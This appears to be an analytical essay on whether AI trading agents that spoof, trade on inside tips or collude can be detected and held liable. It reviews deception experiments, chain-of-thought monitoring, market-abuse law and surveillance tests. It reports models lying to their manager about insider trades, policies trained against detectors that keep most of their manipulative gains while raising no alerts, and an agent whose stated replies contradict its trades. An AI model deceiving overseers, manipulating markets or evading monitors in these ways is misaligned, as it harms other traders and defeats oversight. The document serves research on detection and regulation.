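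The best-known test of whether a trading model commits misconduct without written reasoning is now dated, since it used GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had the model play an investment manager at a fictional firm that badly needed profits. It received a tip about an unannounced merger. In many runs it bought the shares, which is insider trading, and then gave its manager a false account of why. GPT-4 normally reasoned in a scratchpad before acting, but the researchers also ran a version without one. In some of those runs, it still traded on the tip and concealed the reason.

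The scratchpad was therefore not necessary for the trade, although it may have changed how often the trade happened. This fits the ranking, because acting on a tip takes very few steps. The prompt already contains the tip and the pressure to make money, so the only decision left is whether to buy. The experiment is less informative about learned manipulation, because GPT-4 had not learned to trade on tips by earning profits from them. As Shkolnikov points out, the prompt supplied the role and the goal.

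Shkolnikov's own experiments, from September 2026, use the same fictional firm and two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The insider trade has already happened, and the manager asks whether the model received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model preferred to answer "No". In one condition, the prompt gave the model a motive to lie, since an honest report would reverse the trade and forfeit the gains. In another, it also supplied a tactic, describing the trade as the result of public analysis.

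| Extra preference for concealment when the prompt also supplied the tactic | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 48 points | 24 points |
| Answering after some reasoning | 36 points | 29 points |

For the figures in the second row, Shkolnikov cut off the reasoning before the first sentence that committed to an answer. About 87% of the uncut reasoning texts contained the answer, so using them would partly have measured whether the models were consistent with themselves.

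The gap stayed large for both models even when they could reason. It should have nearly vanished if reasoning let them turn a motive into a cover story by themselves. This weakens the idea that a moderately sized model will readily invent a cover story when it can reason, although larger models may do better. The experiment does not update the 2023 ablation, because it measures what a model says about a trade, not whether removing the reasoning would have prevented the trade. The gap between the two prompts also cannot show whether reasoning made concealment more or less common overall.

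### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary both whether a profitable abuse is available and whether the model can reason in text. Nandi and colleagues did part of this by running their models in markets where prices reacted to the volume on the book, so that a false order could pay, and in others where prices never reacted. The difference had no detectable effect on the models' alerts when they made markets. But reasoning was off throughout, and the models had no training on profit in that market. The new experiment would start with a language model that has already learned to trade for profit, with reasoning on, in a market where abuse pays.

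The two markets should match in everything except the opportunity for manipulation. For spoofing, honest traders should still be able to use volume imbalance to predict prices, and only the effect of the model's own large orders should disappear. Otherwise the model might trade differently because the order book no longer helped it predict prices. The model must also be able to tell the markets apart, for instance from a sentence in the prompt about how other traders react to large orders. If it couldn't, it would start out behaving the same way in both.

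The researchers would run the model many times in each of the four conditions and count how often the abusive sequence occurs. The figures here are invented:

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable abuse available | 40% | 38% or 0.5% |
| No profitable abuse available | 10% | 10% or 0.5% |

The 10% matters because an honest trader sometimes produces an identical-looking sequence, such as a large bid that it cancels on bad news before selling. Suppose there are 1,000 runs in each condition with reasoning on. The sequence appears in 400 runs where abuse pays and in 100 where it doesn't. At least 300 of the 400 therefore depended on the opportunity, so the bound that Bürger and colleagues use is

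R = (0.40 − 0.10)/0.40 = 0.75

Suppose also that the model admits its purpose in the text in 15% of the 400 runs, or 60 of them. The monitorability score is then

M = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20

At most 60 of at least 300 opportunity-driven sequences came with an admission. With this many independent runs, sampling error would put M between roughly 0.15 and 0.25. The range would be wider if many runs shared the same sequence of market events, because those runs would not be independent.

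The interpretation of the score depends on the runs with reasoning off. If the abuse still occurs in 38% of them, the model hardly needs written reasoning to commit it. The low score is then not very surprising, because the text may only comment on an order the model would have placed anyway. A firm in this position should not rely on reading the reasoning, and switching it off would not protect the market either. The reasoning-off runs without the opportunity provide a check. If the sequence appeared in 38% of runs with the opportunity and 36% without it, the model would be repeating the sequence whether or not it was profitable.

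If the abuse rate without text falls to 0.5%, the case meets the standard that Bürger and colleagues set for necessary reasoning, which is a rate below 1%. A score of 0.20 would then be much more worrying, because the model could hardly commit the abuse without writing, yet a monitor reading that text would find an admission in only 15% of the abusive runs.

Showing that the true rate is below 1% can take more than 1,000 runs. Bürger and colleagues could read the probability of a single answer directly from the model's output, but a sequence of orders has to play out in full. Five abusive runs in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, while ten in 2,000 would lower that limit to about 0.9%.

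The low rate could also arise because a model that has always reasoned before trading might trade badly when it can't. To check this, the researchers should give it an honest task with about as many dependent steps. If its performance on that task collapses too, switching off the written reasoning has removed general competence, and the low rate is not evidence that the abuse in particular needs written reasoning. They should also switch off notes and any hidden memory that lasts between periods. The model could reason in its notes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the amount of hidden reasoning is unlimited when a model has a persistent memory nobody can read.

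Researchers need fixed rules for counting abuse and admissions. *When Agents Collude* (2026) sensibly counts a run in its insider-trading test only if the agent commits the trade, however strongly its reasoning leans that way. Admissions should count only if they come before the order. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, a model chose at random and then gave an explanation that fitted its choice, although no such reason had existed beforehand. A trading model that explains itself after the order could confess to a plan it never had, or give an honest-sounding reason that had no influence on the order.

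Researchers can also test the model's written reasoning by replacing it instead of switching it off. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which the implanted plans were about avoiding a price war. Here, researchers could replace the model's reasoning with an honest argument for a plain sale and let it place the order. If the model still posted the false bid, that text was not controlling the bid. This test avoids asking the model to trade in a way it has never practised, although the replacement text may be unlike anything it would write.

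Even a clean result of 0.5% would be provisional, because it describes the model only after its current training. The researchers could train the same model further on profit, this time with reasoning off throughout. If the abuse rose to, say, 35%, the model would have needed written reasoning only until it had practised without it. If the abuse did not return, they could conclude only that this amount of training had not been enough. The amount can matter a great deal, since Q-learners rarely found the price war until they had far more experience than the language models.

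## Is it manipulation in law if nobody intended it?

In the United States, a false order is spoofing only if a person intended to cancel it. If a policy trained only to maximize profit learns to place false orders, nobody may be guilty of spoofing. In the European Union, an order can count as manipulation because it is likely to mislead, whatever its sender intended.

Suppose a firm trains a market-making policy on profit minus a penalty for inventory. Nobody mentions false orders in a message, a prompt or a line of code. The policy posts large bids, sells on the other side and then cancels the bids.

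### The US rule depends on intent

In 2010, Congress banned spoofing in futures markets, along with anything "of the character of" spoofing or commonly known to traders by that name. The definition quoted earlier follows in brackets. In a leading criminal case, the appeals court treated the bracketed words as the definition of spoofing, although "of the character of" looks broad enough to cover an imitation that a trading policy has learned. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) explained in *USA v. Michael Coscia* that prosecutors must show that a person had the specific intent to cancel the orders when placing them, but do not have to show that the orders moved the market.

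In the example, the engineers intended to make money and did not know the policy would post these bids. A court could use a payoff test like that of Cartea and colleagues to find the bids' purpose, but the result would describe the policy, and prosecutors can charge only people and firms. The test would also clear some policies. In the Apple illustration, the plan paid more when the large bid filled, so even a policy that could form intentions would have had no reason to aim for the bid's cancellation.

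Even in a civil spoofing case, the CFTC must show "some degree of intent, or scienter, beyond recklessness", according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* (scienter means a guilty state of mind). The wording of the statute supports this. As quoted in *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets*, the neighbouring ban on disrupting the closing period covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading, while the spoofing ban mentions only intent.

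The general ban on fraud and manipulation is broader because Regulation 180.1, the rule the CFTC adopted under it, covers reckless as well as intentional deception. Recklessness means a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is hard to believe the person did not know what was happening. The CFTC adopted the rule in July 2011, according to the Northern District of Illinois' *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* (2016), in which the agency charged a trader under both this rule and the spoofing ban. A separate ban on price manipulation requires intent to create an artificial price, so it would be no easier to apply to the firm.

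### What convicted Michael Coscia

Coscia's case is the natural comparison because he also used software to trade. In 2011 he placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, and cancelled the large ones. One round in copper futures, selling five contracts and buying them back, took about two thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million in about ten weeks. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

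The jury had to infer his intent, partly from testimony by the programmer, Jeremiah Park, and partly from the trading record. The firm in the example would leave a different set of evidence:

| Evidence against Coscia | Equivalent for the learned policy |
|---|---|
| He asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" | A request for profit and low inventory |
| Park testified that he designed the large orders to avoid being filled | Engineers could describe the training, but no such design |
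| The code cancelled large orders after a short time, after a partial fill, or once the small order had filled | Learned numbers, from which an analyst might recover a similar rule |
| On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders filled, against 0.08% of his large ones | Possibly a similar gap |
| Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, against 65% for other high-frequency traders | Possibly a similar gap |

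The trading record might look much the same, but there would be no evidence of what people planned. Ripple wrote that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, but that the jury could rely on all of it together. The fill rates were persuasive partly because two people had chosen the rules that produced them. If training produced the rules, the same fill rates show what the policy does, but not that anyone wanted it.

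Coscia's account comes close to describing reinforcement learning. He told the CFTC that he had watched the screen and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger, so he made a program to create lopsided markets. Asked why the program cancelled only the large orders when they risked being filled, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury had good reason to reject this answer because Coscia had asked for a decoy, but an engineer who gave a similar answer about a learned policy might be telling the truth.

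### The EU rule depends on the signal

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), begins its definition of manipulation with the effect of an order. Article 12 treats an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers an order that secures an abnormal or artificial price, which could include a pump. The article expressly includes algorithmic strategies and the cancellation of orders. The consolidated version of December 2024 on EUR-Lex (2024) has the same wording.

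There is an exception, but the firm would have to prove that it had legitimate reasons for the orders and that they followed an accepted market practice. A national regulator must already have approved that practice, after considering factors such as its transparency and effect on liquidity. A regulator seems very unlikely to approve large bids that a program posts to help itself sell.

The drafters left intent out of this part of the article but required a state of mind elsewhere in it. Someone who spreads false information, or submits false figures for a benchmark, commits manipulation only if they "knew, or ought to have known" that the information or figures were false. The benchmark clause also covers any other behaviour that manipulates the calculation, without that condition. This could include a policy that distorts a benchmark by trading, as in Shearer and Rauterberg's simulation.

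The firm in the example would therefore probably be in breach from the first misleading bid. Under the EU rule, a regulator does not need to find a person who planned the manipulation, but may still have to work out what the order was for. The investor in the earlier example, who cancels a genuine bid on bad news, also leaves other traders with a wrong impression of demand, but her bid was not false when she placed it. To call the policy's bid false, a regulator has to explain how it differs from hers, and the obvious difference is that its function is to help a sale.

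Individuals are harder to hold liable than the firm. When a company commits manipulation, Article 12 extends to the people who "participate in the decision" to carry out the activity. It is unclear whether that means the manager's decision to run the policy or a decision to post the false bids, which nobody made. Criminal liability is also narrower, since a separate directive requires EU countries to criminalise serious manipulation only when it is intentional.

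### Before and after the first warning

Knowledge makes a large difference in the United States. These are likely readings of the two federal rules for futures, not decisions by a court:

| What the firm did | Spoofing ban | Ban on reckless deception |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for false orders, found none and launched the policy | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |
| Launched it without any such test | Unlikely to apply | Arguable |
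| Ignored a clear warning from the exchange | Arguable | Likely to apply |
| Confirmed the pattern and kept the policy running | Likely to apply | Likely to apply |

In the last row, somebody knows the policy posts bids it will cancel and chooses to keep using the policy. That person is in nearly the same position as Coscia, who also left the individual orders to a program. They could argue they wanted the profit and only tolerated the bids, but this is a weak defence if the profit comes from the bids.

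The harder cases are in the middle, where a firm ignores a warning or launches without a test. A firm that ignores a warning does not necessarily know that the warning is right, although US courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. A firm that launched without a test might once have called learned spoofing unforeseeable, but that has been harder to argue since November 2023, when Cartea and colleagues published the conditions under which a profit-seeking market maker should be expected to spoof.

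A failure to supervise is easier to prove than an intent to cancel orders. CFTC rules require registered firms to supervise their trading diligently, and a firm can break these rules without intending any manipulation. However, the duty does not cover every trading firm, and the finding would be that the firm supervised badly, not that it spoofed.

In the EU, a warning creates a duty to act, though it does not decide whether Article 12 applies. Under Article 16, anyone who professionally arranges or executes transactions must have systems to detect suspicious orders, and must notify the regulator without delay if they reasonably suspect manipulation. If the firm's staff suspected the policy and did not notify the regulator, that would be a further breach.

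### Testing a policy that keeps changing

EU firms must also test and validate each algorithmic trading strategy before using it and after any material change, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its briefing on 26 February 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding and says it includes a section on artificial intelligence to help supervisors assess new risks.

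According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective, such as market making. Each strategy must be testable and open to supervisory scrutiny. This definition fits a learned policy well enough when it starts trading, but is harder to apply if the policy keeps learning. In the market maker's table of action values, one update could raise the value of a large bid just above that of a small one, and the policy would begin to spoof. Its objective would still be market making, and 212 of the 213 values would be unchanged. The duty would cover this change only if firms judged whether a change is material by what the policy does, not by how much of it has changed. Kurshan and colleagues object more broadly that one-time validation is inadequate for systems whose behaviour changes,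 and that periodic reviews are too slow.

On 13 April 2026, the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) warned that AI-driven trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). The AFM had already told firms to focus on machine learning in their compulsory 2026 self-assessments of their trading algorithms.

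These statements call for firms to manage a risk but do not settle who is liable when a learned policy spoofs. The enforcement cases described here do not settle it either, because Coscia commissioned programs that Park designed by hand, and the oil trader clicked his own orders. The US CFTC was still applying the intent-based definition in May 2026.

### Does a learning system escape the law?

In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a summary of their longer article with Wolf-Georg Ringe, Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) argue that liability based on intent and causation could "cease to function" when self-learning agents abuse markets. These "black box" agents could discover old and new forms of abuse without anyone programming them to, and their developers may be unable to explain or predict what they do. Nobody would have planned the abuse, and it may be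 impossible to trace how the system arrived at it.

The part about intent is convincing for US spoofing law, but opacity is a separate problem, and solving it would not supply the missing intent. An analyst could read the whole spoof from the market maker's small table of values, and still no person would have intended to cancel the bid. Even if nobody understands a large neural network, the exchange's records can clearly show that its large bids never fill.

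Opacity can even hurt the firm when the firm bears the burden of proof. In insider dealing cases, EU law presumes that a trader who possesses inside information has used it. Poelzig and Dittrich, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would attribute knowledge to the firm if its AI system processed the information as input. A firm that cannot reconstruct its system's decisions then has almost no way to rebut the presumption, although it may have a defence if it took effective organisational precautions. Similarly, a firm that cannot explain its policy's orders will struggle to prove that it had legitimate reasons for them, as the exception in Article 12 requires.

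One reply to Azzutti and his co-authors is therefore that the law need not require intent. If the rules are based on effects, require supervision and hold firms strictly liable (without proof of fault), the firm pays whether or not anyone planned the abuse. This would largely solve the problem of attribution. It would also give firms a reason to penalise spoofing during training, which matters because a fine has no effect on a trading policy until somebody changes its reward or switches it off.

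The first of two remaining difficulties is detection. If regulators catch one spoofing policy in 20, the penalty has to exceed 20 times the gain to make spoofing unprofitable on average. *AI trading and the limits of the EU MAR enforcement regime* argues that detection is especially hard in the EU's fragmented, cross-border markets, and that the current regime fails to make wrongdoers bear the costs of what they do. Azzutti (2022), in *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime*, proposes several layers of liability, "bounty-hunters" to help enforce the rules, and a more harm-centred definition of manipulation. The last proposal suggests that he does not think Article 12 has closed the gap.

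The other difficulty is separating spoofs from honest cancellations. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible distinguished his orders from theirs. Judge Ripple replied that Coscia's conduct was clearly within the ban, and that the intent requirement limits whom prosecutors can charge. Honest traders cancel in response to something that happens after they place an order, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to fill. If Congress dropped intent from the ban, it would need another way to tell the two apart, or market makers would risk punishment for ordinary cancellations. Strict liability is easier to defend for civil penalties than for prison sentences, and it would work best with a test of what an order contributes to the policy's profit.

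### Collusion is harder to reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements and other forms of coordination between firms, but trading programs may learn to hold back without either, as those of Dou and colleagues did. The EU's manipulation rule covers behaviour that secures an artificial price, and informed traders who hold back do keep the price further from the asset's true value. However, an order isn't false just because it is smaller than it could have been, and a rule against trading too little would be very hard to apply. The clause on dominant positions covers "persons acting in collaboration", which again suggests that some joint action is needed.

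### What would a chain of thought prove?

If a language-model trader wrote "post a large bid so that buyers follow, then sell and cancel" and then did so, the text would be strong evidence of what the bid was for. In a case like Coscia's, it could serve the same purpose as Park's testimony about the decoy. To show that any person shared the plan, an investigator would also need to know who read the text and when. If a compliance officer read it on Monday and the policy was still running on Friday, the firm had been warned and let it continue. If the text sat unread in a log, it is better evidence of poor supervision than of intent.

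The absence of such a sentence proves much less. Suppose an investigator thinks a model is equally likely to be manipulating the market or trading honestly, and that manipulating models state their purpose in 15% of cases while honest ones write something similar in 1%. (These figures are invented.) Finding the statement raises the probability of manipulation from 50% to 94%, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 46%. The 94% figure also depends on honest models rarely writing such things, and many of Tran and Yu's agents wrote about price wars they never started. If honest models wrote such statements in 5% of cases, finding one would raise the probability only to 75%.

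A firm might also offer clean reasoning text in its defence, for instance to show that it had legitimate reasons under Article 12. A court should give this little weight, because Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results suggest that the firm may be able to tidy up what the model writes without changing its trades much. The firm could also switch reasoning off and have no text to hand over. It may have an innocent reason, such as speed or cost, but switching reasoning off just after a warning about false bids could be evidence that somebody preferred not to know.

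## What can be tested when the reasoning text shows no plan?

A firm can test a trading policy for abuse without reading any text the policy produces. The available tests depend on what the tester can access. A regulator usually has only the orders, while the firm that built the policy can also run a copy of it in a simulated market.

| Test | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate whether abuse would be the best policy | Market data and the reward | Depends on the market model |
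| Search the trained policy for the abusive sequence | The policy, and usually a simulator | Can miss rare sequences |
| Remove the profit from the abuse and compare behaviour | The policy, its training set-up and a simulator | Simulated traders may not react as real ones do |
| Look for abusive sequences in live trading | Complete order records for each account | False alarms |

### Before the policy trades

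The test that takes the least work doesn't need a trained policy. A firm can measure how often orders fill in each state of the order book, as Cartea and colleagues did, and calculate whether the best policy under its own reward would spoof. If it would, the firm can change the reward or the permitted order sizes before training. The calculation does not show which policy training will find.

After training, a tester can search the policy itself for a large order followed by an order on the other side. The market maker's table of action values is small enough to search completely. Each of its 33 states leads to at most two others after a large order, depending on whether one unit fills, so a tester who follows the preferred actions has at most 66 two-step paths to check.

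A neural network can face too many situations to list, so the tester has to sample them. If 3,000 simulated sequences contain no spoof, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. A market maker that acts once a second makes 23,400 decisions in a US trading day, so that rate could mean 23 spoofs a day. The sample also has to include situations where spoofing is profitable. A policy that spoofs only when it owns shares would pass tests that always start with no shares.

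Finding that a policy places large bids before sales does not establish the function of those bids. To test it, the firm can retrain the policy in a market where other traders ignore its large orders and everything else stays the same. If the bids disappear, their function was probably to move the order book. Retraining is necessary because the existing policy may have no input that reveals the change.

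Retraining can also give misleading results. In Cartea and colleagues' model, large and small orders are equally good once the tilt is removed, so the retrained policy might still choose large ones by chance. A small penalty on order size would make small orders the better choice.

### When one control hides another

TradeGauntlet, the simulated order book in which two Claude models made markets, compares gates, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, with detectors, which examine orders afterwards and raise alerts. Nandi and colleagues generate the random price changes in advance, so they can replay a session with a different gate or with the book's effect on prices switched off. For each control, they measure what it detects, how much of the gain from moving prices it removes, and what it costs honest traders.

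These controls can interact to make an alert count meaningless. One gate limited an account's standing orders on each side to twice the usual volume at the best price, while one detector raised an alert at three times that volume. With the gate on, the detector could never raise this alert, whatever the trader was doing. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded against its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions without a gate and in none with one. The gate rejects such orders automatically, so the improvement was not evidence that the model had become more careful. The gate also reduced the model's two-sided trading by about 15%.

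The researchers tested the detectors on scripted honest traders and 24 trading schedules found by an automated search. The search rewarded schedules for gaining from the price response and penalized them for setting off the conduct rules, which are fixed definitions of suspicious patterns.

| Detector | False alarms, large market maker | False alarms, other honest traders | Searched sessions flagged |
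|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 2,400 |
| Ratio of order messages to trades | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 | 1,816 of 2,400 |
| Trained classifier | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |
| Any of the three | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |

The conduct rules have some value, since they flagged 64 of 100 randomly chosen schedules. The classifier had trained on schedules of the same type, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Nandi and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no real cases of manipulation to test against, and that the strategies, labels and detectors all came from one project. The table therefore can't show how accurate any of these detectors would be on a real exchange.

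Their results also show why a tester should compare behaviour and not just profit. With a price response fitted to Microsoft shares, a patient, honest market maker gained more from it than any of the searched schedules did. Those schedules lost money overall, and the price response only reduced the loss. A test for profit from moving prices would therefore have flagged the honest market maker rather than the schedules.

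### Single requests and whole episodes

A control that checks orders one at a time can miss manipulation made up of ordinary-looking steps. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied this on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 agents traded for 72 rounds, sent messages and could create tokens. The prompts told one agent to launch a token, attract buyers and plan an exit, so the experiment does not show that models invent such schemes. In four of the eight runs, another language model reviewed each financial request and allowed, flagged or blocked it. Flagged requests still went through, and the reviewing model did not check messages.

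The reviewer labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible abuse but blocked only 503 of them. It blocked 45.8% of those it labelled pump-and-dump, 11.2% of those it labelled coordinated manipulation, and none of the 41 it labelled spoofing. (These are not detection rates, because the same reviewer supplied both the label and the verdict.)

In one run, an agent created a token called MOON and held 35 million units. A promoter publicly predicted a three- to fivefold price rise, and a small trader bought, citing the promoter's analysis. In rounds 49 to 52, the reviewer blocked four requests by the creator to swap tokens. In round 53, it flagged another but did not block it, and by the end of that round the creator held nothing. Li and colleagues cannot tie the drop in holdings to that one request, and they do not claim that anyone lost money.

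Whether a sale is part of a pump-and-dump depends on who created the token, what the promoter claimed and who had already bought, but the reviewer did not have the other agents' messages. Li and colleagues suggest keeping a blocked request on record as part of the episode, so that a control can assess the next attempt in light of the earlier ones.

The relevant sequence is shorter for spoofing. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) points out that the trades can look legal while the false orders leave a pattern across several price levels. Tests can also check whether an account's large orders ever fill and whether it usually trades on the other side before cancelling them.

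Language models are not yet the best tool for recognizing these patterns. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, on 900 trading records, half of which belonged to a manipulation. The models saw each record with up to four neighbouring records on either side and had to decide whether it was part of a manipulation. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are correct with the share of abuses caught, ranged from 61% to 71%. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 900 other labelled records, scored 89% and made no mistakes on spoofing. But the records came from templates, and a real exchange has few reliable labels to train on.

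Collusion requires a different test because traders who collude by holding back place no false orders. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes auditing a seller's records for regret, the extra profit it could have made by replacing its prices with better ones while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the pricing game described earlier, two firms that both charge 2.00 each earn 1.50 times the competitive profit. Either could have earned 1.89 times the competitive profit by charging 1.80 alone, so its regret is at least 0.39 times that profit per period. The seller has to keep extra data for the audit because nobody can observe demand at prices it did not charge.

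*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may miss prices above the competitive level. In the example, a price of 2.00 would be the best reply if a unit cost about 1.63 to make instead of 1, so a regulator who couldn't rule out that cost couldn't object to the price. High regret can also come from poor learning. To tell poor learning from punishment, a tester needs a copy of the market, as in Tran and Yu's deviation test.

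All of these tests depend on complete records. *Market Watch 79*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a firm that wrongly believed for several years that its surveillance covered certain orders on one venue. Its other orders kept producing alerts, which may have falsely reassured it. The FCA later examined ten firms of different sizes, according to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that some had not done enough to keep their surveillance in line with their trading.

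### Why most alerts would be false

Abuse is presumably much rarer in a real market than in a test where half the records are manipulative, and this greatly reduces the value of an alert. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sequences is abusive, and a detector catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. (These figures are invented.) In 100,000 sequences, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
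|---|---|---|
| 100 abusive sequences | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 honest sequences | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are true. Luo and colleagues' classifier would do worse. Its reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 10% of honest records, so if 1 in 1,000 records were abusive, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be true.

A spoofing detector can be highly accurate and still catch no spoofing. In a market simulation by Koduru, one detector was about 99% accurate but had an F1 score of zero, because it had learned to classify almost everything as normal. GPT-4 also detected no spoofing when it saw only single snapshots of the market, without the sequence of events.

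So many alerts are false that a firm can't reasonably shut down a policy after each one. Collecting more alerts may not help, since an honest market maker that resembles a spoofer will keep setting off the same detector. A test on a copy of the policy can instead show whether it keeps placing the large orders when they no longer help a trade on the other side.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a test catches 90% of the abusive cases and clears 95% of the honest ones. Applied to the 1,089 alerts, it would leave 81 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 62% of the remaining alerts would be real. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If all the alerts came from 20 policies, the firm would only have to test those 20, and it could reuse the simulator for each one.

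### Honest cancellations and unrealistic simulators

Cancellation is a poor basis for an alarm because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders. One control in TradeGauntlet rejected new orders from accounts that had recently cancelled more than 90% of their orders. In simulated one-hour sessions, a large honest market maker subject to this control and the size limits traded 75% less because the cancellation control repeatedly locked it out. Separately, when an honest market maker slightly changed how often it renewed its orders, the conduct rules went from raising no alerts to raising alerts in 39 of 40 sessions.

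Exchanges and firms can reduce such errors by setting thresholds for each market. According to a JD Supra article about the FCA's findings, a single threshold for all instruments may be too high for some and too low for others, or produce many false alarms.

Tests on copies avoid some of these errors but depend on the simulator. Nandi and colleagues compared their fitted price response with ABIDES, a separate simulator in which prices move only when other trading agents react. The fit predicted that an order display six times the usual depth would move the price more than three times as far as one equal to it. In ABIDES, the larger display moved the price no further. A simulator can therefore exaggerate what a large false order would earn. If its traders react too little, it can also make a profitable abuse look useless, and testing a policy trained there would not reveal what it might learn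 in a live market.

Whether a schedule sets off the conduct rules also depends on the price path. Schedules that never set off the rules on simulated paths did so in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions when the researchers replayed them on real price paths for Microsoft and Intel. When the researchers repeated the search on real paths, alerts fell to 3 or 4 of 30 sessions.

### What happens when training targets the detector

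If a firm penalizes high detector scores during training, the policy learns to lower its score, but it may still continue the abuse. Byrd's guided agents scored as nearly honest on his recognizer, yet the fast traders lost far more to them than to an honest policy. In TradeGauntlet, under a strong price response, a fixed manipulative schedule set off alerts in all 100 test sessions. The search found another schedule that kept about 81% of the gain without setting off any alerts.

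Detectors that read a model's internal activity can fail in the same way. *A Push Down the Mountain*, an unfinished manuscript by Harrison Margolin, describes a simulated silver market in which Gemma 3 12B trades for a bank. An agent at another bank repeatedly asks Gemma to help move the price. The manuscript reports that a classifier reading the model's internal state could predict fairly well whether it would trade as asked. Margolin then altered that state to make the model more likely to refuse. The classifier no longer flagged anything, but in two of the four conditions the model still sold as asked in more than 90% of its replies.

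A firm should keep at least one detector out of training and measure the harm to other traders directly. If the score penalized in training falls while the harm stays the same, the policy has probably learned to avoid the detector.

### What reading the text still adds

Reading the reasoning text is cheap and can reveal a written plan before the order goes out. Tran and Yu spent $3 to have a small language model answer six yes-or-no questions about samples of their traders' notes and reasoning. The model detected talk of punishment among traders instructed to punish and almost never among the others. A keyword search would have been less useful, because all 48 uses of "punish" in 382,700 notes and reasoning traces from traders without such instructions referred to how the market responded.

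Messages can also provide an early warning. In the MOON episode, the promoter sent a private message in round 2 about a few rounds of hype followed by an exit, 51 rounds before the creator's holdings reached zero. In the silver simulation, one agent wrote that it would place a small sell order to push the price down further and perhaps trigger a client's stop-loss, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. The agent wrote that this would help the other bank. A monitor that read this before releasing the order could have blocked it.

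Reasoning text also helps monitors in settings other than trading. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run some of their layers repeatedly and found that monitors did much worse when they saw only the models' actions than when they read the reasoning. In several examples, the final answer left out a connection that was explicit in the reasoning.

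But the silver simulation also shows how poorly an agent's words can match its trades. In the main experiment, the agent traded in the requested direction after 55 of 300 requests. In 53 of those 55 cases, its message to the other bank did not agree to the request. It agreed in words to 33 requests but followed through on only two. Its reasoning never used words such as "manipulation" or "illegal" in the 55 cases, although it used them in 21% of the cases where it did not trade as requested. Some of the 55 trades may have had other motives, since the score counts only their direction.

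A trader's explanation can make a reviewer less accurate. Luo and colleagues asked models to judge whether orders from a simulated trader were valid. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of 128 invalid orders when it saw the rules, the account and the order. It accepted 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation, and 2 when the researchers told it to check the explanation explicitly. The other three models showed no clear effect. In one case, a trader noted that a share price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% limit, then tried to sell at that price while claiming to comply with every rule.

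It makes sense to judge the orders before reading the explanation. Xia and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against logs that nobody can alter. If a model wrote that it sold because the spread was wide, the log can show whether the spread was wide at the time.

A written plan to mislead other traders should prompt an investigation even if the orders look ordinary. Reasoning text that shows no such plan should be treated as weak evidence of innocence when the abuse could be a learned reaction, such as spoofing or copying a rival's price. It is somewhat stronger evidence for a scheme with many steps that depend on one another, if the firm has compared the model with reasoning on and off and found that it can't carry out the scheme without written reasoning.
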